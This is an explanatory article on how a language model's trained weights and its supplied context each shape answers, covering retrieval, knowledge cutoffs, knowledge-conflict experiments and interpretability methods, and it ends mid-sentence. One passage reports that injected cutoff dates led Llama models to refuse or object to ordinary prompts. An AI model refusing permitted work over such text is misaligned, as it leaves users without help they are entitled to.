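# Trained weights and supplied context as two ways of controlling a language model

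## What the weights hold and what the context holds

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. What it writes depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the network that it learns in training, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The context is all the text the model receives for one response, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. A fact or a rule can come from either one. For example, a model may name the capital of Peru because thousands of training documents mentioned it, or because a user pasted in a page from an atlas.

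Whether a fact is stored in the weights or the context affects how easily people can keep a model's answers correct. Anyone with access to the context can rewrite it in a minute. To change the weights, a developer has to train the model further, and nobody can look up a fact in them as they would in a document.

### How a model produces text

Models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network returns a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and so on. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again. If it draws "all", the probability of "the" as the next token rises to 0.77.

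Write x for the question, c for all other text supplied with it, θ for the weights, and y for an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. The probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x, c) = p(y₁ | x, c) × p(y₂ | x, c, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on the weights θ, since they define the function p. For each factor, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. For example, a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e² (about 7.4) times as probable.

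Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant how many days they have to return a kettle. The numbers here are invented, and only two candidate tokens count. With no other text supplied, the logits are 5 for "30" and 3 for "14", so the model answers "30" with a probability of 88%. The shop then adds its returns policy, which sets a limit of 14 days, to the context c. The weights stay the same, but the logits are now 4 for "30" and 8 for "14", so the model answers "14" with a probability of 98%.

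Training sets those weights in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. The weights come to hold facts as a by-product, because the network can't reliably complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" without some information about Virginia Woolf. Jurafsky and Martin report that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on much less text. One common kind, instruction tuning, uses hundreds of thousands of questions with answers and other instructions, and it makes the model more likely to continue a question with an answer.

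A model's weights normally do not change after release. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the vast majority of providers give a model with new weights a new version name.

### What enters the context

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, treats the context as everything the model receives when it generates a token. That can include:

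- the system prompt, which holds the instructions that a developer or operator places before the user's messages
- the user's messages
- passages that a search over a document collection has found
- tool results, such as the output of a web search or of a program that the model has called
- worked examples of a task, from which a model can pick up the pattern with no change to its weights (in-context learning)
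- notes that the model saved earlier and that the software loads again
- the model's own earlier text.

Operators don't write all of this themselves, and sometimes they don't know it is there. A chat template, the code that arranges messages into the format a model expects, may add its own lines. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examined templates that put today's date and the model's training cutoff into the system prompt. The Llama template hard-codes the cutoff as December 2023. When some dates appeared next to this cutoff, Llama models lost 10 points or more on standard tests, and 11% to 52% of their outputs in those cases contained refusals or objections to the date.

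The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. That is room for several long books, but models recall what is in the context less accurately as it grows. Anthropic says this happens in all models, though less in some. When a conversation nears the limit, the software can replace it with a summary, and any detail missing from the summary no longer affects the model's output.

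### Parametric and non-parametric memory

The usual terms for this contrast, parametric and non-parametric memory, go back to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Its system joined a text generator to a search index. The parametric memory was the 400 million parameters of the generator, BART. The non-parametric memory was the index, which held Wikipedia as of December 2018, cut into 21 million pieces of 100 words.

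For each question, a retriever turned the question into a list of numbers, compared it with similar lists for all 21 million pieces, and returned the closest few. The generator received the question and a retrieved passage z joined together as one text. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, the system then averaged over the passages and gave more weight to those that the retriever had scored as more relevant:

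p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), summed over the retrieved passages z

Here z plays the part of c. Many later systems skip the averaging and put all the passages into one context.

In the paper's most telling experiment on control, Lewis and colleagues swapped the system's index. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the wrong index, the scores fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. Swapping the index updated the system's answers without further training, which a model with only parametric memory needs to keep up with the world. The researchers also pointed out that people can read and edit the index because it is plain text.

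The weights still contributed. On one set of questions, the system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. In another test, when it wrote quiz clues about Hemingway, the passages influenced the first token of a book title but had little effect on the rest. Given only "The Sun", BART without retrieval completed "The Sun Also Rises" from its weights.

BART is tiny by 2026 standards, but the distinction has lasted with a small change of wording. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, contrasts what a model has encoded in its weights with what it can take from the text supplied to it. "Contextual knowledge" is narrower than "non-parametric memory". A document collection is an external store, and only the passages that the search returns enter the context, so a document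 the search misses has no influence on the answer.

### Knowledge cutoffs

Because the weights stop changing, they hold information only up to a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic gives June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2. Information about later events has to come through the context.

A cutoff is less exact than a date suggests. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) note in *FinCutBench* that a tester can check the date on every document supplied to a model but can't see directly how far the knowledge in its weights extends. To measure this, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all about financial facts that became public in that month. The models answered closed-book, with no passage to consult. For each model, they fitted a curve with a high level, a decline and a low level, and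 took the first month at the low level as the boundary.

The boundary matched the maker's official cutoff for Claude Haiku 5.5 (June 2026) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (March 2026). It was later than the official cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, whose boundary was also June 2026, and for GPT-5.6 Sol, which has an official cutoff of February 2026 but reached its low level only in June. Haiku 5.5's accuracy started to fall in October 2025, so its knowledge becomes sparser over about eight months.

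Asking a model for its training cutoff is a poor substitute for measuring it. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, while Anthropic stated January 2025 and the benchmark detected a late drop in performance in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3-0324, whose maker published no cutoff, answered September 2023, but the benchmark measured July 2024.

### Persistence, legibility and controllability

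Three properties are useful for comparing weights and context. Persistence is how long an influence on the model lasts without anyone supplying it again. Legibility is how well a person can tell by inspection what the model has received and what it will do with it. Controllability is how quickly, precisely and reliably people can add, change or remove an influence.

| | Weights | Context |
|---|---|---|
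| Persistence | Lasts through every response until someone retrains or replaces the model | Lasts for one response, unless the software sends the text again |
| Legibility | Low: billions of numbers, which people mostly study through tests | High for what the model has received, since it is text; its effect still needs testing |
| Controllability | Slow to change, with possible side effects on other knowledge | Quick and exact to edit, but the model may not follow the text |

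A system prompt works only because the software sends it with every request. Developers who want its effect without sending it can train the model to behave as if the prompt were there, a method called context distillation.

The side effects in the table are a known problem with knowledge editing, which alters selected weights to change a single fact. Augenstein notes that such edits can unintentionally change other knowledge and erase rarely mentioned facts. Continued training is still expensive and still requires checking what else has changed.

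### A refund period changes from 30 to 14 days

The shop with the kettle shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 for orders placed from March 1. Customers who ordered earlier keep their 30 days. How the shop makes this change depends on whether the old rule is in the model's weights or in its context.

Suppose a shop's refund rule is in the weights, because the shop fine-tuned its assistant on past conversations with customers. To change the rule, staff have to write new training examples, including some for older orders, run the fine-tuning again and release a new version. They can't check the result by reading the weights, so they have to ask the assistant about refunds in many different wordings. They also have to ask about the 30-day free trial and the 30-day price guarantee, in case the training changed those answers too. They can undo the change by loading a saved copy of the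 old weights, but this also removes everything else the assistant learned in the new training run. If the shop rents a model and the provider doesn't offer fine-tuning, the shop can't change the weights and can only supply the new rule as text.

If the rule is a line in the system prompt, staff rewrite the line, and the next response uses the new text. They check the change by reading the prompt and then running a set of test questions. To undo it, they restore the old line, and a version history will show who changed it and when. However, a conversation that was already open may contain the assistant's earlier answer of 30 days, which stays in the context beside the new rule.

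If the policy is in a document collection, staff replace the policy page and update the search index. Then they look for other copies of the old rule, which might be in the FAQ, a PDF for shop assistants, or last year's newsletter. They can find these by searching the collection for "30 days", and they can check which passages the search returned for each test question. They can undo the change by restoring the old page. The likely failure is that they miss a copy and the model receives both the old rule and the new one.

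A real case of this occurred on July 1, 2025, when Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested how models handle the change. Seven small models with no knowledge of the reform in their weights answered between 71% and 98% of the questions correctly when given a passage written after it. When they received an old and a new passage of the same kind, 14% to 30% of their answers were out of date, and printing the date on each passage recovered at most 4 points. Five models that did have the reform in their weights gave outdated answers in 0% to 5% of cases, but they also differed from the small ones in size or maker, so their prior knowledge may not be the whole reason. For the shop, removing the old page from the collection is safer than relying on a date at the top of it.

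### Text that is easy to change, weights that decide its effect

In p(y | x, c), the shop controls c and can change it at any time. But the weights θ determine how the network uses c, and training fixed them before the shop wrote any context. Training therefore also determined how strongly a line in a system prompt counts against a pattern in the weights, and whether a date in the context changes the answer. This is the main difficulty with control through context. It is clearest in a knowledge conflict, where the supplied text and the weights disagree, but it can arise even when the weights contain the right answer.

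Phan and Nguyen found that larger models could know about a reform of provinces without reliably using it in their answers. Of the 67 models they tested, at least 20 could give the new provinces when a question mentioned the reform. But when asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Putting today's date in the system prompt did little for models that answered without first reasoning in writing. Of 12 such models, 10 still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of 80 test addresses. The position of the date made a large difference. When the question began with "as of" and the date, and the models reasoned first, seven of eight never gave only the old province.

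Including a date in the question also lowered the accuracy of two of those seven models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, by about 20 points on communes whose province had never changed. The two models began to place such communes in a neighbouring province.

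## When a model follows the supplied text and when it follows its memory

Two of the best-known experiments on knowledge conflicts since 2021 had nearly opposite results. Models often kept the memorised answer in one, but nearly always gave the answer in the supplied passage in the other.

### How researchers test a conflict

The basic test has three steps. The researchers first ask a question closed-book and record the answer, which shows what the weights produce alone. They then supply a passage that supports a different answer and ask again. Finally, they count how often each answer wins. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, summarised the count as a memorization ratio:

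M = m / (m + s)

Here m is the number of responses that give the memorised answer, and s is the number that give the supplied answer. If 100 responses contain 20 memorised answers, 60 supplied answers and 20 others, M is 20/80, or 25%. The ratio leaves out the other answers, so a low M doesn't prove that the model read the passage correctly.

### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre and colleagues created their conflicts by changing a name. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. When they asked the model whom the US fought in the First World War, it still answered "Germany".

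One experiment used T5, a text generator fine-tuned to answer questions with a passage at hand. It included only questions that T5 answered correctly with the unaltered passage. When the passage was altered, T5 kept the original answer in up to 20% of cases after fine-tuning on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions from web searches, and in up to 75% after fine-tuning on questions about news articles. Many other answers matched neither the original answer nor the altered passage. For example, given a passage in which "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile", the model translated the name as "the oiled bird".

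Larger versions of T5 stuck to memorised answers more often. On questions whose answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data, M rose from under 15% with 60 million weights to at least 50% with 11 billion. The more often the fine-tuning passages lacked the right answer, the more often the finished model ignored a passage. Adding passages with swapped names to the fine-tuning data nearly removed the problem, and M fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions with familiar answers.

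Swapping one name for another can leave a passage that makes little sense. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. They had ChatGPT write complete passages instead. One described Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and the site of the royal palace, and cited a government website. The researchers also checked that each memorised answer was stable. The model had to write a short text supporting its closed-book answer, then give the same answer when it received that text as a passage.

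The models mostly kept their answers after a name swap, but changed them when the passage was fluent. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions built from Wikidata, M was only 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2 when every supplied passage contradicted the memorised answer. Both tests used the same models, so the quality of the passage must explain much of the difference.

The effect also appears in newer models. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights. They compared a bare false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the claim. In all 31 models, the supplied answer was more probable after the passage than after the bare statement, by a median of 19 percentage points.

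These tests mostly replace a correct fact with a false one, whereas a designer usually wants to replace a wrong or outdated answer with a right one. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues tested that case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024). They collected questions that a model answered wrongly from memory, then supplied a real document containing the right answer. Three open models kept their original wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. But two of them, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, gave the right answer about 77% of the time on average. Most of their failures were new wrong answers, so a correction can fail even when the model drops the memorised answer.

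### Passages on both sides

The balance changes when the context also supports the memorised answer. Xie and colleagues measured M on PopQA with different mixtures of passages for and against that answer.

| Passages for the memorised answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
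| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |

With equal numbers of passages on each side, a model that favoured neither would have an M of 50%. ChatGPT was below 50% with one passage on each side and above it with two. GPT-4 was above 50% both times, and it kept the memorised answer half the time even when passages contradicting that answer outnumbered those supporting it two to one. On the most popular subjects, GPT-4's M reached 80%. Passage order also had a large effect on some models. PaLM 2's M was 39% when the passage supporting the memorised answer came first and 72% when it came last.

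*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found a similar bias with swapped names. The model leaned towards the original answer when the researchers altered only some of the passages, and memorization was still 2% to 15% when they altered all of them.

### The three-regime account

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such results only seem to contradict each other, because the experiments set up different situations. The paper distinguishes three, which it calls regimes:

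- A document appears alone. The outcome depends mainly on how coherent the document is.
- A document competes with the memorised answer, which is also in the context. The outcome depends mainly on how well the model knows the fact.
- The instruction specifies which source to use. The outcome depends mainly on the instruction.

Jeripity Venkata put 450 PopQA questions to five models. For each question, one sentence stated a false answer, such as naming David Nutter as the director of a film by Gus Trikonis. In one condition, this sentence came directly before the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's answer from memory, and the next user message presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a further experiment with 100 questions, the prompt contained an instruction to use either only the document or the model's own knowledge. The table shows how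 often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

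The instruction had the largest effect for four of the five models. The subject's popularity mattered most when the model had already given its own answer. In that case, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 94.6% of questions about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 71.0% of questions about those with the most. Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell from 84.6% to 53.8%, while Gemini's hardly changed. The form of the conversation also mattered. When a single message merely told GPT-5.5 what it had answered before, it switched 98.2% of the time.

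Some of the false sentences were absurd, which may explain part of Llama's lower rate for a sentence alone. One named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the US senator Rand Paul.

The experiment supports the claims about competition and instructions better than the claim about coherence. Jeripity Venkata did not vary the quality of the document and relied on the contrast between Longpre and Xie. The paper also gives a rate of about 47% for memorised answers in Longpre and colleagues' work, but Longpre and colleagues report up to 20% for one version of T5 and up to 75% for another. The direct comparisons by Xie and by Fouilhé are better evidence that coherence matters.

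The high rates for a sentence alone include many cases where one wrong answer replaced another, because the models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly closed-book. Some of the resistance may come from a tendency to stay consistent with earlier text, since a model's earlier answer is part of the context. This can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier answer was there for both obscure and famous subjects, yet resistance was higher for the famous ones.

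### Tasks that call for memory

A model should not always follow the passage. To check a doubtful article, for example, it has to draw on what it learned in training. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested the same conflicts between passage and memory in different tasks to see how much the task changes the results. They first found facts on which a model answered consistently across several wordings of the question. They then prepared passages that supported the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributed them to the planet's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

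In one task, the model had to answer from memory and ignore the passage. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a supporting passage and 71.8% with an absurd one, but only 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not this pattern. In another task, the model had to answer only from the passage. GPT-5.2 also made errors here, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with supporting ones.

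Sun and colleagues' results look worse than Jeripity Venkata's, where instructions almost completely controlled GPT-5.5. Differences in the test materials probably explain some of the gap. Jeripity Venkata used single unsupported sentences, and the instruction to use memory warned that the document might contain errors. Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from datasets of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so the passages gave real support for the other answer. An instruction to ignore a document is probably least reliable when the document is convincing.

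The same problem affects models that grade other models' work. In a small check by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the humans agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on a scale that corrects for chance). In one case, a passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil, so the expected answer to whether home treatment was possible was "yes". The response followed the passage, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was harmful.

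Supplied text can also suppress memory without contradicting it. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, built EchoQA, a benchmark that uses only facts the model has already recalled correctly without supplied text. They then added passages that contradicted the fact, were irrelevant to the question, or supplied half of the answer and left the other half to memory. In an example of the last kind, the passage says that Z-man was born on Earth, and the question asks for the shape of the planet where Z-man was born.

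Although the models were instructed to combine the passage with their own knowledge, GPT-4o chose "unknown" for 50% of a set of factual questions when the passage was irrelevant, and Llama 3.1 70B did so for 55%. On scientific facts, all the models disregarded their own knowledge in more than 60% of cases. A passage that supplied only part of the answer could be worse than no passage. On scientific questions that needed both the passage and the model's own knowledge, Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" 24% of the time with no passage and 63% with a helpful one.

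When the passages were irrelevant, asking the models to write down what they knew before answering sharply cut "unknown" answers, to 0.5% for GPT-4o and 2.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, chose "unknown" for only 6% of the same questions without this instruction. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B date from 2024, and the result may not carry over to current models. The test was also multiple-choice with "unknown" as an option, which may have made models abstain more often than they would in conversation.

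### How training sets the balance

Pretraining only rewards a model for predicting the next token, and nobody specifies how it should settle conflicts between the supplied text and its memory. To find out how models come to settle them as they do, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. Each of the 50,000 people had a birth date, birth city, university and major, and the researchers controlled how the documents presented these facts.

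When each training document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to read them from the context. When documents described each person twice in different words, it learned both skills, because the first description helped it predict the second. But when the context contradicted a memorized fact, this model followed the context even if it could recall the fact with near certainty.

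The researchers next introduced errors into 1% of the facts in the first descriptions. As training continued, the model relied more on its memorised answers, since copying from earlier in the document no longer always worked. As a result, by the end of training it could correctly read only 31.5% of the facts about new people from the context. This figure rose to 84.0% when a few people appeared very often in the training data and most appeared rarely, as happens in real text. With this training data, the model kept its memorised answers for the most frequent people and followed the context for the rarest.

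That pattern matches the effect of popularity in tests of large models, but not every model shows it. Fouilhé and colleagues found that memorised answers were clearly more common for frequently mentioned countries in 17 of the 31 models they tested. The largest, Qwen3-32B, did not show the effect, possibly because its much larger training set covered even rarely mentioned countries well.

Instruction tuning can switch a pretrained model from mostly following its memory to mostly following the supplied text. Kim and colleagues measured this in Pythia-6.9B, an open model. Before tuning, when the two conflicted, it gave the memorised answer 87% of the time and the supplied answer 5% of the time. After tuning, the figures were 18% and 78%.

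However, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested models repeatedly during instruction tuning and found that their reliance on context first rose and then fell. Llama 2 7B followed the context in about 30% of conflicts at the start, 60% at the peak and 35% later. Its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving during the fall, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the decline. Comparing a model only before and after tuning, as Kim and colleagues did, can't show such a peak.

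Goyal and colleagues traced the fall to training examples in which the context repeats what the model already knows. One example might state that Emmy loved playing the violin and ask which instrument Emmy played. The weights hold nothing about Emmy, so the model has to read the context. If the example is about Einstein instead, the model can answer just as well from memory.

Training changes the weights most in response to examples that the model predicts badly. At first these are the ones like Emmy's, and they push the model towards the context. Once it handles them well, examples like Einstein's have more influence, and the model can improve on them by relying on memory. The researchers proved that this can happen in a simplified one-layer network. Let p(c) be the probability of the answer in the context and p(a) that of the memorised answer. The share of the context answer after training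 step t is

C(t) = p(c) / (p(c) + p(a))

and for a suitable step size, C(1) is greater than both C(0) and C(2).

Experiments on a full-size model supported the explanation. When Goyal and colleagues removed the 25% of training examples whose answers the model could best predict without the context, the model's reliance on context barely fell. It still fell when they instead removed examples that mentioned the facts in the test, or kept only examples that came with a context.

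Adding passages with swapped names to the training data, as Longpre and colleagues had done, helped on biographies of real people with some details changed, but not on instructions to end a famous quotation with a different word. With one training set, it also lowered accuracy on ordinary reading questions from 76% to 62%.

A developer can also choose whether the tuning examples contain a context. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, tuned two versions of the same models, one with relevant passages in the examples and one without. On a test of knowledge conflicts, the version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned with passages scored 72.3%, against 60.7% for the other. But models tuned with passages did worse when they had no passage and had to rely on memory. Mixing the two kinds of example about equally gave the best balance in a single model. Keeping both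 versions, and using one for questions with a passage and the other for questions without, worked better still.

### Predicting whether a correction will take hold

These experiments suggest that a model will usually follow a clear statement that the shop's refund period is now 14 days instead of 30, if nothing else in the context conflicts with it. The five models in Jeripity Venkata's test followed a lone false sentence 85% to 99% of the time, and a shop's own policy is more obscure than most of the subjects in that test. However, none of the experiments tested a conflict with a general pattern, such as a 30-day refund period that appears in the model's training data for thousands of other shops.

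The main danger is that the old number appears elsewhere in the context. Kortukov and colleagues found that a model was more likely to keep its wrong answer if the passage with the right answer also mentioned the wrong one. A policy worded "14 days (previously 30)" is therefore probably riskier than one that gives only the new period. Customers who ordered before March 1 keep their 30 days, so the shop can't remove the old number altogether, and staff should test questions about both groups of orders. If the assistant has already told a customer "30 days", starting a new conversation removes that answer from the context.

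Telling the assistant to answer only from the policy should also help, but it makes the assistant more likely to repeat any mistake in the policy.

The shop still has to test the exact prompt it will use, because small changes in the surrounding text can have large effects. In Fouilhé and colleagues' experiments, rewording the question changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. The largest change came in Qwen3-14B, when they replaced a plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". In Pythia-2.8B, putting 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of supplied answers from 29% to 93%. In one of the Ministral-3 models, the same kind of prose lowered that share by 39 points. They did not test large commercial models, where the effects may be smaller.

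Switching to another model also calls for new tests. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. On average, this training lowered the share of memorised answers by 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 21 points in Ministral-3 Instruct.

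## How the choice between memory and context is made inside the model, and how to shift it

A designer who wants a model to rely more on a document can reword the prompt or train the model again. Researchers have also found ways to increase this reliance while the model is running, without changing its weights. Some of these methods change numbers the network computes partway through, so researchers first had to find where in the network the choice between memory and context happens. Other methods change only the final logits.

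### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32. For every token in the context, the network keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds something to it. The layer's attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Its feed-forward part then processes each token's hidden state separately. After the last layer, the network turns the final token's hidden state into logits for the next token.

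Suppose a passage gives the capital of France as London, and a user asks what the capital is. Attention heads can carry "London" from the passage to the end of the question, where the answer begins, but "Paris" has to come from the weights. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) proposes that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a name once enough of its tokens have appeared to identify it, and attention heads then pass those facts to other tokens. If this hypothesis is right, both answers reach the end of the question through attention heads, so the heads are a natural place to look for the choice between them.

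### Memory heads and context heads

In 2024, Jin and colleagues proposed that some attention heads, which they called memory heads, promote only the memorised answer, while others, called context heads, promote only the answer in the context. A researcher can test a head by knocking it out (setting its output to zero). If the answer in the context then becomes more probable, the head was favouring memory. Their method, PH3, removed heads of one type to make the model rely on the other source.

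Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that the same head can act as a memory head with one prompt and a context head with another. They tested Gemma 2B on world capitals, giving it either a single false sentence or a persuasive false paragraph. Of the four strongest memory heads with the sentence, two acted as context heads with the paragraph. Knocking out one of these two raised the probability of the false answer by 13 percentage points with the sentence and lowered it by 17 points with the paragraph.

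Removing ten heads at once helped less than removing three, although each of the ten had helped when removed alone. With a false paragraph in its context, the model gave the true capital a probability of 3%. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%. With the top ten removed, it was 14%.

The researchers explained this with a small two-layer network that can both recall facts and repeat text from its context. Its first head passes information about each token to the next token, and its second head uses this to find the text to repeat. Without the first head, the second recalls a fact instead. A method that tests the heads separately labels both as context heads and removes them, which also removes the memorised answer.

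Li, Chen and Tong designed their own method, JUICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), to avoid this problem:

1. They score the heads on four examples that cover different kinds of conflict. They keep only heads whose effect is never harmful for any kind, and typically use about five.
2. They run the model on the user's prompt and save the outputs of these heads.
3. They run it again and add a scaled copy of each saved output to the same head. A negative scale weakens the head and a positive one strengthens it.

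The saved outputs come from a run that nobody has disturbed, so changes to early heads can't distort the corrections to later ones.

The main results cover three models and six kinds of facts, such as book authors and company founders. When the context contained a persuasive false paragraph, the models gave the true answer less than 1% of the time. Instructing them to answer from memory raised this to 4–20%, and JUICE raised it to 73–85%. The heads were chosen using only world capitals, yet they worked for other subjects too. But all the models were small and had no instruction tuning, which probably made the written instruction less effective than it would be in a modern assistant.

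### A single direction that switches between the sources

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the point at which a model chooses between its memory and the context. They began with a task in which each prompt contains a false statement, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. Given the statement "The capital of France is London", the right answer is "Paris" if the model is told to ignore the context and "London" if it is told to use only the context. A model scores a point only if it gets both versions right, so one that always relies on the same source scores zero. After fine-tuning on this task, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 scored 85% to 95%.

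The researchers then searched for the layers that affect the choice between memory and context. They ran the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two prompts that differed only in the instruction, and saved the attention heads' outputs at the last token of one prompt. While the model processed the other prompt, they replaced the attention outputs of some layers with the saved ones. If the answer switched, those layers carried information that the choice depends on. Testing every combination of the model's 32 layers would take more than four billion runs, so they used a search whose number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of layers. It looks for a continuous range of layers that brings in the other answer, then adds any later layers that suppress that answer.

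Replacing layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. These layers seem to carry the instruction's effect rather than the answer, because "London" remained improbable inside the network until after layer 24. Experiments with pairs of prompts that had the same instruction but different answers supported this, as layer 24 was necessary for transferring either a memorised answer or one from the context.

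The next step was to look for the choice within the hidden state after layer 16. Write h for the hidden state at the last token, which is a list of 4,096 numbers, and u for a direction in the same space, with length 1. The amount of h that lies along u is a single number, u·h. Minder and colleagues trained u, with the model's weights frozen, so that swapping this one number between two prompts would switch the answer. They could then remove the written instruction and set the number themselves:

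new h = h − (u·h)u + ku

The first two terms remove h's component along u, and the last adds a new one with a chosen value k. They used k = 6 to favor the context and k = −6 to favor memory. The rest of the hidden state stays the same.

With this change, the fine-tuned model scored 83% without any instruction, compared with 95% when it had the instruction and no intervention. The same direction also worked in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had never been fine-tuned on the task. With it, that model scored 73%, far more than it did with written instructions. The base model, which has no instruction tuning, scored 0% with it when the prompt had no examples, but did very well when the prompt contained ten worked examples. Minder and colleagues found directions with a similar effect in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

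This is good evidence that the direction influences the choice, since changing it changes the answer. It also works in models without the special fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning used something already there. But these results don't show that one number determines the answer in every conflict. The researchers trained u on cases with exactly two possible answers, and it worked best when the model could copy the answer from the context. It worked less well when the context changed only one step of a calculation, for example when the context said that 5 + 1 = 8 and the question was to find (5 + 1)/2.

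Many real answers combine memory and context. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) studied models that were explaining their answers, and found that it took two directions, rather than one, to separate the contribution of memory from that of context. On a single scale from memory to context, an answer that draws heavily on both can look the same as one that draws on neither.

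Other evidence suggests that using the context takes more of a model's hidden state than choosing it over memory does. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) scrambled the 205 of 4,096 hidden-state directions in Qwen3-8B that have the least direct effect on the logits. Doing this in layers 16 to 19 made the model much less likely to follow the context but left its recall of facts largely intact. Scrambling other directions in the same layers damaged both.

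### Context-aware decoding

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced context-aware decoding, which can also shift the balance and requires no knowledge of heads or layers. It runs the model on the question with and without a passage and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs.

As before, x is the question, c is the passage and y is a possible next token. The ratio p(y | x, c) / p(y | x) shows how much the passage has changed the probability of y. It is above 1 for tokens that the passage makes more probable. Context-aware decoding multiplies the usual probability by this ratio, raised to a power a that the designer chooses:

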